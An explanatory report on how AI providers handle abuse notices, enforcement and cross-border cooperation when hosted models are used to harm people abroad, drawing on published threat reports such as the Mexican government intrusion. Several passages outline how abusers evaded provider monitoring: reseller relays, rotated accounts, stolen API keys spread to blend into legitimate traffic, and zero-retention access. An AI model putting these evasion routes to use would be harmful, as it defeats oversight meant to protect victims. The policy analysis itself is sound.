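# When an AI model is used to cause harm abroad: the provider's duties to receive notices, respond and cooperate

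## Who is involved when a model in one country is used to harm people in another

A company can run an AI model in one country and answer requests from customers in dozens of others. Some of those customers use the answers to attack, defraud or threaten people, who may live in neither the customer's country nor the company's. The company may then hear of the harm from a victim or security researcher abroad, or from a foreign government that has no authority over it. From then on, it could have duties of notice, response and cooperation under a law, a contract or an industry code. These duties cover how it checks the claim, how fast it acts, which records it keeps, what it gives foreign investigators and whom it warns.

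The *provider* is the company that runs the model and answers requests to it over the internet, whether or not it trained the model. *Foreign harm* is harm to people, companies or public bodies outside the country from which the provider operates. A *notice* is a message telling the provider that someone is abusing its service. Anyone can send a notice, and the sender is called the *notifier*. A notice does not by itself legally bind the provider.

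### From the abuser to the victim

In an invented case, a fraud ring in country A wants to rob the customers of a bank in country C. The ring's members do not write C's language well, so they build a small program that uses a language model running in country B to write text messages in the bank's style. Each message links to a copy of the bank's website that the ring hosts on a rented server in a fourth country. The program reaches the model through a *model API*, the interface through which customers' programs send requests to a hosted model and receive its output. Every request includes a key, a secret string of characters that the provider uses to identify the account to bill.

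The ring bought access to the model from a *reseller*, a business that buys access from the provider and sells it on. The ring's program sends its requests to the reseller's server, which forwards them to the provider under the reseller's own key. The account belongs to the reseller, not the ring, so the provider knows only the reseller.

Such resale is common, at least among researchers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell indirect access to models such as GPT-5, from the American company OpenAI, and Google's Gemini, including to buyers in countries that the official providers do not serve. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17. Only one service had a valid company registration, and four had closed by the time the paper was written. The team found these services through the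 code behind academic papers, so the counts describe resellers that scientists use; resellers with criminal customers presumably have even less reason to give their names. The team also tested 24 model connections sold by three of the services, using a fingerprinting method that infers from the answers which model produced them, and 11 failed the check. The model named in the ring's program may therefore not be the one that produced the messages, and a notice may go to a company that had no part in them.

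A large cloud platform can openly stand between the customer and the developer, as Amazon and Google do when they run models that other companies trained. The cloud platform is then the provider, because it answers the requests, and the company that trained the model is the *developer*, which may not see any of them. According to the AWS documentation page *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon stores all requests to Claude Fable 5, a model developed by Anthropic, for up to 30 days and does not share them with Anthropic. Google Cloud requires customers of the same model to let it share their requests with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Anthropic might therefore be able to find stored requests after receiving a notice if the abuser used the model through Google, but not if they used it through Amazon.

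Another firm may also have modified the model before it reached the user. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that such changes can weaken the original safeguards, and that the original developer is unlikely to foresee all of them.

Police in C have the complaints and can follow the stolen money, but they have no power over the provider. Courts in B have that power, but there are no victims in B to prompt them to use it. Somebody has to persuade the police in A to arrest the ring.

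### What the provider can see and do

The notice comes from the bank. Its security team has found a copy of the ring's program on a badly secured server. The program contains the name of the model, the address of the reseller and the ring's instructions to the model, and the team sends all of it to the provider in B. No account at the provider is in the ring's name, so the provider's best chance of finding the ring's requests is to search its stored requests for the wording of those instructions.

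The search's success depends on what data the provider keeps. *Content data* is what a user wrote and what the model answered. *Non-content data* includes account details, payment records, network addresses and times of use. In its report on government requests for the second half of 2025, OpenAI similarly counts names, email addresses, payment information and transaction history as non-content, and the text or files that go into and come out of its services as content.

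By default, OpenAI keeps logs of its customers' API use, which may contain requests and answers, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or third parties from harm. If the bank's team finds the program six weeks after the last message, the content is probably gone, though the reseller's account details may well remain. Some approved customers also obtain terms, called Zero Data Retention, that keep their content out of these logs. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) previews an automated check for such customers that looks for patterns across related requests. OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. To confirm a notice by reading the requests, they would have to ask the customer, who may choose to share them. An honest company would probably agree, but a reseller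 that depends on customers like the ring for its income would have a strong reason to refuse. Anthropic, by contrast, required business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of retention, as Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

If the search leads to the reseller's account, the provider can read the ring's other requests and may find messages aimed at a second bank, in a country that nobody has warned. The provider can *preserve* the data, which means keeping it from deletion until an authority obtains the right to see it. It can warn the second bank. It can also take action of varying severity against the account. Google's *Abuse monitoring*, a page for customers of the Gemini API, lists an email to the customer, a limit on use, a temporary suspension and, as a last resort, permanent closure.

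Suspending the reseller's key would stop the ring's requests through that account, but it would also cut off all the reseller's honest customers. Providers make mistakes with such measures. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about a tenth of those appealed (Anthropic, 2026). The ban total covers all kinds of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, so it does not measure harm abroad.

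### How a web host differs

People who report abuse on the internet have long dealt with web hosts and internet access companies. *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime* (Jhaveri, Cetin and colleagues, 2017) describes how a notifier usually writes to an intermediary, a company that has a business relationship with the owner of the affected site or machine. A web host that receives a report can suspend access to the site, remove the infection itself, or ask the owner to clean up the site. In the invented case, the host in the fourth country can take the fake bank site offline, so the links in messages already sent stop working.

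The provider in B has no such option, because the messages left its servers weeks ago and are now on phones in C. Closing the account makes it harder for the ring to produce more messages but does not remove those already sent. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* makes a related argument about Grok, a model inside the social network X that users prompted to produce sexualised fake images of real people. It argues that deleting images and punishing users does not address the underlying problem while the model can still produce new images on request, and that an image made in one country can circulate in another within minutes. X also hosted the images, so it could at least delete what its users had posted, which a provider that only sells access through an API usually cannot do.

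The host's advantage is limited. Jhaveri and colleagues describe how volunteers tried to force fraudulent banking sites offline and saw them return quickly. The model provider may also have evidence that the fake site's host lacks, such as the ring's own instructions and perhaps a list of targets. The bank's team wants the host to remove the site, but it wants the provider to end the ring's access, preserve the evidence and warn anyone else in danger. A rule copied from web hosting would therefore fit the provider badly, because it would centre on removal.

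### Notices, orders and referrals

A case like this leads to three kinds of communication, one of which is the bank's message. They are easy to confuse because all three may involve police and concern the same account.

| | Who sends it | Does it bind the provider? | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice coming in | Anyone | Not by itself | The bank's team reports the ring's program |
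| Order coming in | A court or authority | Yes, if the sender has legal power over the provider | A court in B, at C's request, demands the reseller's payment records |
| Referral or warning going out | The provider | Its own choice, unless a law requires it | The provider alerts the second bank and the police of that country |

A notice gives the provider a reason to check its own records and enforce its terms of use, but it doesn't give the bank a right to learn who the reseller is. Under the older practice that Jhaveri and colleagues describe, acting on a notice is largely voluntary, and an average-sized hosting or internet access company can easily receive thousands of reports a day.

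An *order* is a legally binding demand to act, preserve data or hand it over. OpenAI (2026) asks American authorities for a subpoena, court order, search warrant or equivalent before it discloses non-content data, and for a warrant or equivalent before it discloses content data. An order that police in C obtain from their own court may have no force in B. OpenAI's American company accepts foreign legal process in some cases. In others, the police must use a channel between governments, such as *mutual legal assistance*, the procedure by which one state asks another to obtain evidence for it. Which company the police should address also depends on where the user lives, because OpenAI's Irish company serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland under Irish law.

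Two kinds of official request resemble orders for data but do not compel the provider to disclose it. A preservation request only stops the provider from deleting data. Anthropic received seven in the second half of 2025 and notes that such a request does not itself require it to disclose anything. An emergency request asks for data without the usual legal process, and the provider decides whether to comply. OpenAI limits these disclosures to cases involving danger of death or serious physical injury, so an ordinary bank fraud would not qualify.

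A *referral* is a report that a provider sends to police on its own initiative. The rules on what a provider may volunteer can differ from the rules on what it must surrender. Anthropic says it answers government requests only when they come with valid legal process, except in emergencies that may result in imminent physical harm or death. *Anthropic's new privacy policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this promise is stronger than the company's binding privacy policy.

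A provider can send far more reports than it receives government requests. For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 government requests for non-content data, 146 for content data and 28 emergency requests, compared with 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American body that collects reports of child sexual abuse material. These reports are not referrals in the strict sense, because American law requires providers to report such material when it is apparent. But they suggest how many reports a provider may send once a statute specifies both the offence and the recipient. The page's headline figures do not count notices from victims or researchers.

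### Models that anyone can download

All of this assumes that a provider runs the model. But some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone can then run a copy on a private machine. If the ring had used such a copy, the bank's team would have had no provider to write to. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with an API, whose operator can check who its customers are, monitor for misuse and enforce its rules. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer of a downloadable model can neither trace a particular misuse to its source nor take the weights back.

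The ring might even use a copy running on somebody else's machine. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a 293-day scan of the internet that found 175,108 machines in 130 countries that outsiders could reach and that ran models through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware. Depending on the method, the researchers could not classify the network behind 16 to 19 per cent of the machines. More than a third of the machines appeared only once. The scan did not measure how many of them criminals used. A notifier may have nobody to contact, since a machine in a private home may have no abuse desk and no identifiable owner.

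Even when a model's weights can be downloaded, there may still be someone who can receive notices about its misuse. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run, which gives a fraud ring of modest means a reason to rent access from a company that hosts one. That company can receive notices like any other provider. A site that offers the weights for download can also receive notices, but, much like a web host, it can take down only its own copy. A small model run on a laptop may be good enough for short fraud messages, however, and no duty on providers would cover that use.

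### What a duty has to settle

Anyone drafting a duty for the case of the bank in C has to decide first who owes it. The reseller sold the access, the provider ran the model and the developer trained it, and these may be three companies in three countries. The drafter then has to decide whether any email that alleges abuse triggers the duty, or only one that contains something the provider can check against its records. The drafter also has to set how soon the provider must act, given that new messages may go out every hour and the stored requests may disappear after 30 days. Another decision is which records the provider must be able to produce to show what it did, since some of its customers have terms under which it keeps no content at all. The drafter must also decide whether the duty is owed to the bank that sent the notice, the customers who lost money, the police of C, or only the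 authorities of B.

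## How AI providers respond to abuse today

Outsiders learn most of what they know about how AI providers handle abuse from *threat reports*, in which a provider describes abuse that it found and stopped on its own service. OpenAI published such reports in February, June and July 2026. The longest recent one is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. It covers operations, from espionage and fraud to weapons design, that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026.

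Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the team that investigates such cases, describes the usual procedure. The team learns of suspicious activity from detection software, the company's enforcement staff, outside partners or public sources. Investigators then examine the activity to understand what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user was. The company bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its automatic filters and rules, and then shares them with governments, other investigators and the public "when relevant". The procedure does not require the company to reply to the person who reported the abuse, and it sets no deadline for any step.

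### The intrusion into Mexican government bodies

One of the most detailed public accounts of harm abroad came from Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, in February 2026, rather than from an AI provider. According to Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, Gambit's researchers were testing new ways of watching hackers online when they found openly accessible material from recent attacks. It included long conversations in which someone used Claude, Anthropic's model, to break into Mexican government computers. The attacker had also used OpenAI's models.

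The dates below come from Claims Journal and two later articles, Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government...* and VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. All three rely on Gambit for their accounts of the attack.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | The intrusion begins |
| December 2025 | Mexican officials say they are investigating breaches at several public bodies, without mentioning AI; a link to this case is uncertain |
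| Mid-February 2026 | The intrusion ends |
| Not public | Anthropic and OpenAI first hear from Gambit, and each bans the attacker's accounts |
| 24 or 25 February 2026 | Gambit publishes its first findings; both providers confirm the bans to the press |
| 10 April 2026 | Gambit publishes the full technical report, which it had held back |
| 10 September 2026 | Anthropic publishes a threat report that covers the same months and does not mention the case |

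According to Claims Journal, Gambit alleged in February the theft of 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, voter records, civil registry files and government employees' login details. Claims Journal names eight affected bodies: the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, four state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility. The April report counts nine. It also lists 15.5 million vehicle records, 3.6 million property owner records and 2.28 million other property records, according to Live Science. Gambit's director of threat intelligence calls the 195 million "identities", but Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so the figure presumably includes companies, dead people or duplicates.

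Other details changed between February and April. The attack's reported length grew from about a month to about seven weeks. In March, Gambit described a small group, probably fewer than five people, but its April report describes a single operator. Anthropic and OpenAI could help settle these points because they know when the accounts were active and how the user paid. VPN Central's writer found no statement about the case on either company's website.

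Both companies answered journalists. An Anthropic representative said the company had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts, and that Claude had refused some of the attacker's requests as the campaign began. OpenAI said it had identified attempts to use its models against its rules, that its tools had refused to comply, and that it had banned the accounts. It also said it valued Gambit's outreach.

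OpenAI's February answer, given before Gambit's figures were public, is hard to reconcile with the April report. By Gambit's count, the attacker wrote a program that passed stolen data through OpenAI's API and got back 2,597 structured reports on 305 internal servers. Perhaps the models refused openly hostile requests but processed the data when the requests looked like ordinary analysis. For Claude, Gambit recovered 1,088 logged prompts, which led to 5,317 commands on the victims' systems. Anthropic's own logs would have contained the same prompts for as long as it kept them.

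Several of the supposed victims deny being breached. The electoral institute said it had found no breach or unauthorised access in recent months. The state of Jalisco said that only federal networks were affected. The tax authority did not comment at first, but SC Media, a security news site, reports that it dismissed the claim. Mexico's digital agency would not discuss the breaches, and the remaining bodies did not immediately reply.

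These denials are weak evidence, since an agency may have missed the intrusion or may prefer not to admit it. Gambit had its own interest in the story, because it released its findings together with the news that it had raised $61 million from investors. Dragos, a firm that specialises in the security of industrial systems, provides some support for Gambit's account. Its *AI in the Breach* recounts that Gambit asked Dragos to help analyse the intrusion at the Monterrey utility. Dragos examined more than 350 files from the attack, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. Together with the two providers' bans, this makes it very likely that somebody used both models to attack Mexican public bodies, but it does not confirm how many records the attacker took.

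Nobody has published when either provider first heard of the attack. By 25 February, both had banned the accounts and OpenAI had been in touch with Gambit. Gambit dates the end of the intrusion to mid-February, but it is not publicly known whether the bans ended it. The providers may have acted within an hour of the first notice or taken several weeks. Although two security firms have analysed the case in detail and the press has covered it widely, outsiders still cannot tell whether Anthropic and OpenAI responded promptly.

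The bans may not have stopped the attackers for long either. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, discusses Gambit's findings alongside activity from June 2026 in which attackers also relied on several models. If the same people were behind both, they had resumed their attacks within four months.

### Where the leads come from

In the Mexican case an outside researcher supplied the lead. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a fraud network in Cambodia that OpenAI began to investigate after a lead from the messaging service WhatsApp. OpenAI then banned a network of ChatGPT accounts whose users were probably in or near Poipet, a town that press reports have repeatedly linked to scam compounds.

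The users ran several frauds at once. Some posed as romantic partners and, once they had won the target's trust, introduced a fake investment in cryptocurrency or gold. Others claimed to be paying out bonuses for gambling sites or collecting fines for the police. ChatGPT translated and wrote the messages and produced images of forged passports, legal notices and share purchases. Judging by the scammers' own messages, the network may have been in contact with hundreds of targets, some of whom lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not verify these losses.

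Other conversations dealt with the scammers' workforce. Users kept records of workers' debts, wage deductions and fines, and translated discussions of visas and work permits. Some referred to what looked like detention and attempts to escape. OpenAI therefore had evidence about two groups of possible victims, the people who lost money and the workers who may have been forced to take it from them. It says it shared indicators with industry partners and "relevant authorities" but does not name the authorities, so readers cannot tell whether the information reached a police force able to free anyone. The only date it gives for the investigation is "earlier this year".

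WhatsApp and OpenAI could each see part of the fraud, because a messaging service can see that one account is writing to many strangers and an AI provider can see somebody composing the messages. Anthropic similarly says that it may see a political influence campaign while the organisers are preparing it, but can no longer see it once the material goes out. Notices from abroad cover the part of the fraud that an AI provider cannot observe, which is a practical reason to take them seriously.

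Anthropic says it found seven of the nine influence campaigns in its September report through its own detection or investigations. The eighth was a Russian-run operation that fed propaganda to a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic credits a tip from INPACT and its project All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates Russian activity in Africa, with prompting its review and helping to confirm who was involved. It found the ninth by following up information from OpenAI, which had seen a user return to its platform after being removed. The account Anthropic found produced political posts for Kenya in batches of 50, written to look like the spontaneous opinions of ordinary citizens.

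The report says much less about how Anthropic discovered its hacking cases. It does not say that a victim or foreign government supplied the lead in any case, hacking or otherwise. Such notices may rarely arrive, they may rarely contain enough information to find an account, or the company may prefer not to mention them. The threat reports cannot be used to tell which explanation is right, because they describe only investigations that succeeded and so leave out any notice that a provider ignored or could not match to an account.

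### What a ban can stop

Providers' standard response to abuse is to ban the account, and in some cases this works well. When Anthropic closed an account used to build a tool for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf, the project was still in its pilot stage, and the company found no sign that anyone had used the later stages against real people.

Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to engineer a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system covered all three of the country's mobile networks, with roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic acknowledges that the ban did not affect the finished system, which ran on the service's own computers with a model installed there.

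Users can also return through other accounts or services. In Bangladesh, one man rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake news for rural voters. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave covert access to its models to life scientists in countries Anthropic does not serve. Some were virologists doing research with possible military uses. Anthropic worked with partners to take down the relay networks and informed other AI companies and government authorities, but the operator regained access within days. The platform's customers kept reaching Claude through partner services with zero data retention, a privacy protection that made the abusers harder to find.

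Sometimes an attacker uses stolen access, so the provider has no guilty account to close. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. He spread his requests over several keys so that they blended in with the real owners' traffic. A notifier who reported this attack would have pointed the provider to an innocent company, which would have needed a warning and a new key rather than a ban.

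### Whom the providers tell

Anthropic says that in each case it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". It does not define the phrase, and few of its case descriptions clarify it. The clearest description concerns criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it. Their victims included a French retail chain, an airline whose systems held tens of millions of passenger records and a technology provider from which they took more than a terabyte of data. Anthropic says it contacted government authorities, industry partners and the victims. This is the only case in the report in which it mentions contacting victims.

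Anthropic links one group of Russian hackers to Midnight Blizzard, which Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Anthropic does not say whether anybody warned that authority. A Chinese operation tried to recruit informants among people close to Uyghur fighters in Syria, looking for targets with money troubles or relatives still in Xinjiang. The account of Anthropic's response lists bans and continued tracking but does not mention the people the recruiters had approached.

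A report's failure to say whether the provider alerted the authorities is most striking when the provider had victims' names. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes "Date Bait", a fraud run from Cambodia that used paid advertisements to lure Indonesian men to a fake dating agency. The fraud's staff used ChatGPT to write daily reports that identified each victim and estimated how much money they could still take from him. OpenAI reproduces part of one daily report with the names blacked out, so it had the names of people who were being defrauded, possibly still at that time. It expresses a general commitment to work with authorities but does not say whether it gave these names to the Indonesian police or anyone else.

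The table sets out eight cases with victims outside the United States. "Not given" means that the provider's account leaves the point out.

| Case | Source of the lead | How long the abuse ran | What the provider did | Whom it says it told | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam network near Poipet, Cambodia (OpenAI, July 2026) | WhatsApp | Not given | Banned the accounts; made return harder | Industry partners, "relevant authorities" | Dates, number of accounts, victims' countries, which authorities |
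| "Date Bait", Indonesian victims (OpenAI, February 2026) | Not given | Not given | Banned ChatGPT accounts and one API customer | Nobody named | Whether anyone warned the listed victims |
| Propaganda in the Central African Republic (Anthropic) | Outside researchers | Not given | Removed the account; built new detection | Nobody named | Dates of the tip and the ban |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya (Anthropic) | OpenAI | Not given | Removed the account; built new detection | Nobody named | Dates; who was behind it |
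| About 70 fake news sites run from France (Anthropic) | Own investigation | From mid-2025; end not given | Banned the operator; built new detection | Published indicators for other companies | Date of the ban; the paying clients |
| ShinyHunters data theft (Anthropic) | Apparently own detection | Three weeks on one stolen key; total not given | Banned the accounts; added safeguards | Authorities, industry partners, victims | Most victims' names and countries; when it contacted them |
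| Russian espionage in Ukraine and elsewhere (Anthropic) | Not given | Not given | "Disrupted" the activity | Authorities and partners "where appropriate" | Whether it warned the targets |
| Mexican government bodies (Anthropic and OpenAI) | Gambit Security | About seven weeks, by Gambit's account | Both banned the accounts | Nobody named | When each provider first heard of it |

In none of the eight cases is it possible to calculate the time between the first notice and the ban.

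### How far the reports can serve as evidence

The providers choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says that its cases are the most notable and novel ones rather than typical misuse. Published cases are good evidence that a certain kind of abuse occurs and that the company can sometimes find it, but they reveal little about how often it occurs or how the company treats an ordinary fraud complaint. Martin (2026) observes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the September report lacks broader figures on the scale of the misuse that Anthropic detects.

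A company may also have its own reasons to publish one case rather than another. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) devotes fourteen pages to two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, whose posts attracted almost no readers. One group blamed data centres for rising electricity prices. The other criticised American tariffs and had links to accounts that falsely accused OpenAI of losing users' data. OpenAI has an obvious stake in both subjects. The findings may well be correct, but the report's length is little indication of how much harm the accounts caused. The report also omits how OpenAI found the accounts, when it banned them and whom it informed.

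Companies give few dates, even when they claim to have acted early. Anthropic writes that it stopped the French network of fake news sites before it could build a real audience. By then the network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. As a sign of coordination, Anthropic cites nearly identical articles that appeared on several of the sites within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025. It does not date the ban, but its report covers only abuse that it stopped from December 2025 onwards, so the ban came at least eleven weeks after those articles appeared. Anthropic may have noticed them only in retrospect and acted quickly once it knew. Its claim to have acted early is based on the size of the network's audience, and the speed of its response can't be judged without the date on which the investigation began.

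Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. The study summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, which produced 13,873 observations. About two thirds of the accounts (560) had used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 had used it to move from one compromised machine to others in the same network.

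The team also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of separate scores for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution, and the observed or potential impact. Traditional formulas multiply such factors, so a zero in one makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead because they wanted a user who had built working malware to receive a score above zero even if there was no known victim. That makes sense for deciding whom to investigate first, but it also means that a high score does not show that anybody was harmed.

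The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5 per cent in the first half of the year to 56.1 per cent in the second. The team concedes that better detection may explain part of the increase. It also notes that more users were asking for help with activity inside networks they had already entered, but better detection could have uncovered more of these users too. The rise could therefore reflect more dangerous abuse, better detection, or both.

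The way the team picked the accounts is a bigger problem for judging how fast Anthropic responds. The team chose accounts with enough recorded activity to match against the catalogue. An account that the company closed after its first bad request would have left little to match, so the sample probably over-represents users who stayed active for longer. The study does not give the time from first abuse to ban. The 832 accounts also cannot represent the millions that Anthropic bans in half a year for all kinds of reasons.

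Outside publications can fill some of these gaps. In July 2026 Microsoft described how the Russian hackers had hijacked hotel Wi-Fi, two months before Anthropic published its account of how the same group used Claude, so readers can compare the two. Google has described how groups linked to China and North Korea used its Gemini models to look for software flaws, and identified one of the groups as UNC2814. Such reports help defenders recognise an attacker.

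Anthropic's report is also useful to victims whom the company never contacted. Martin notes that, unlike OpenAI's reports, it includes *indicators of compromise*, technical traces such as internet addresses and file names that security teams can search for in their own systems. A ministry in Asia that finds one of the listed addresses in its records has in effect been warned. But the warning may come very late. The list was published in September 2026, about nine months after Anthropic stopped one operation in December 2025.

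### Reasons for discretion

Some of this silence is justified. If a provider names the police force that is still looking for members of a fraud ring, the ring learns where to expect arrests. Explaining exactly what gave abusers away also helps them avoid detection next time, and Anthropic expects some of the people it has banned to try again.

Victims also have an interest in not being named publicly. The men on the "Date Bait" list had answered advertisements for a dating and escort service, and few would have wanted their names in a public report. ShinyHunters was threatening to publish data it had stolen from companies, and a provider that named those companies would have added to the pressure on them to pay.

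The people behind suspicious accounts may have done nothing wrong. In its cases on biological research, Anthropic withholds the names of the institutions, countries and specific biological agents. It says that the people involved are working scientists, that it does not claim they meant harm, and that identifying them could endanger them. Similarly, some of the people who typed the Cambodian network's fraudulent messages may have been prisoners.

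Providers also have good reason not to promise to inform every foreign government about every case. In Mali, the surveillance system belonged to the state's intelligence service. Several of Anthropic's Chinese and Iranian cases involve security bodies tracking dissidents. In such cases, a rule requiring providers to inform the authorities of the country where the victims live would require them to inform the abuser. The phrase "where appropriate" allows providers to make that judgement, but it equally allows them to tell nobody because doing so is inconvenient.

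These reasons do not explain everything that the reports omit. Publishing the number of days between a notice and a ban would not identify a victim or endanger an investigation, at least once the accounts are closed. More sensitive details can often be published later. Gambit published an outline of the Mexican case in February but held back the technical report until 10 April, about six weeks later, to give the affected bodies more time to deal with the intrusion.

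## Which country can impose duties on a provider abroad

Whoever attacked the Mexican public bodies used the models of two American companies. Mexico's power to require those companies to answer a notice, keep their logs or explain what they had found depends on its *jurisdiction*, a state's legal authority over people and events. International lawyers distinguish between making rules and enforcing them. A state may make rules about conduct abroad if it has a sufficient link to that conduct, and harm to people on its own soil is often sufficient. But its police and courts cannot act on another state's territory without that state's consent. Mexico could therefore pass a law requiring every AI provider in the world to answer notices within a day, but it could make a foreign provider obey only if the provider had assets or business in Mexico, or if the provider's own government helped.

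### Duties that come with selling a service

Legislators have mostly dealt with this problem by imposing duties on companies that offer services in their territory. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online intermediaries such as web hosts and social networks, applies to companies that offer services to people in the EU, wherever they are based. Under Article 13, a company with no establishment in the EU must appoint a legal representative in one of the member states where it offers its service. Authorities can address decisions to the representative and hold the representative liable if the company does not comply. If the company appoints nobody, any member state may take action against it.

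The DSA also contains something close to a duty to answer notices. Anyone may report illegal content to a host, which must confirm receipt and tell the notifier what it decided. But the DSA defines hosting as storing user-supplied information at the user's request. A model API generates new text and sends it back, so these rules may well not cover the provider in the hypothetical bank case.

Article 54 of the EU's AI Act requires a company outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative before it puts a general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks, on the EU market. The representative checks that the required technical documents exist, keeps a copy for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Free and open-source models are exempt unless the Act classes them as posing systemic risk. The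 rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines for breaches since August 2026. They do very little to help a defrauded bank, because the representative answers to public authorities and the documents describe the model, not its users. The duties also fall on the company that develops the model or markets it under its own name, which may not be the company that answers users' requests.

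South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. A foreign AI company must name a domestic agent if it passes any of three thresholds: total annual revenue of 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), AI revenue of 10 billion won, or an average of a million Korean users a day. The agent deals with the science ministry on the company's safety duties. A company that fails to appoint an agent risks a fine of at most 30 million won (about $20,000), which is too small to change a large provider's plans. The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it fines anyone.

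A rule based on where a provider sells access can miss harm abroad. The bank's customers in country C never used the model, and if the provider does not sell access in C, the rule doesn't apply to it. The AI Act goes somewhat further, since it also applies to companies abroad when people in the EU use the output of their systems. A fraudulent text message read in Lisbon might count as such use. Even then, the company would owe only the duties in the Act, which do not include replying to the person who received the message.

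Britain has found it hard to collect fines from companies abroad. Its Online Safety Act covers foreign services with British users but does not require them to appoint a representative. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter from the British communications regulator Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026) reported 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2 per cent of the amount fined. Most of Ofcom's early cases concerned small services based overseas. If such a company has no British assets, Ofcom has to find people or property abroad and then rely on a foreign court to recognise a British judgment. Some companies have deliberately incorporated in places where the public register reveals little about them. Ofcom also cannot ask a court to block a service merely because its provider has not paid.

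Griffiths expects larger firms to pay more readily, since they usually have British assets that bailiffs can seize. The division is likely to be similar among AI companies. OpenAI and Google have staff and paying customers in many countries. The sellers of unofficial model access whom Zhang and colleagues studied, most of whom did not give their names, are unlikely to appoint a representative. A duty of this kind will therefore work best on companies that already respond to correspondence.

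### What the provider's own government owes

Country C can also turn to the government of B, where the provider operates. The legal basis goes back to the Corfu Channel case. In October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states, held Albania responsible in 1949. It did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but it reasoned that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge and that Albania had not warned the ships. The Court relied on every state's obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate the rights of other states. Lawyers call the resulting standard *due diligence*: a state that knows of such harm must take reasonable steps against it, though it need not succeed.

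If C's government tells B's government about the fraud ring, B can no longer claim ignorance. It is less clear that B then owes C anything, because the ring is robbing private people, and private fraud does not obviously violate C's rights as a state. An attack on C's electoral institute or tax authority would more plausibly violate those rights.

In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts included similar ideas in eleven voluntary norms for the use of information technology, and the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by them. Under one norm, states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts carried out with such technology. Under another, they should respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, which would cover Monterrey's water utility but not the men whom "Date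 Bait" defrauded. According to a follow-up report in 2021, a state that receives a notice from another state should acknowledge it and make every reasonable effort to help establish what happened. Acknowledging the notice does not mean accepting that it is correct. That is a sensible rule for companies too, but the norms apply to governments.

Governments disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany and the Netherlands treat it as existing law. Britain argued in 2021 that states had chosen to describe it as a non-binding norm, so their practice did not yet establish a rule of customary law (law that arises from what states consistently do because they believe they must). Israel and New Zealand have expressed similar doubts. Even if due diligence is binding, the obligation falls on B's government, not the provider, so a victim cannot sue an AI company for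 breaching it. B has to use its own law to make the company act, and if B has no suitable law, C can only complain through diplomatic channels.

### The Paris Call and a model law

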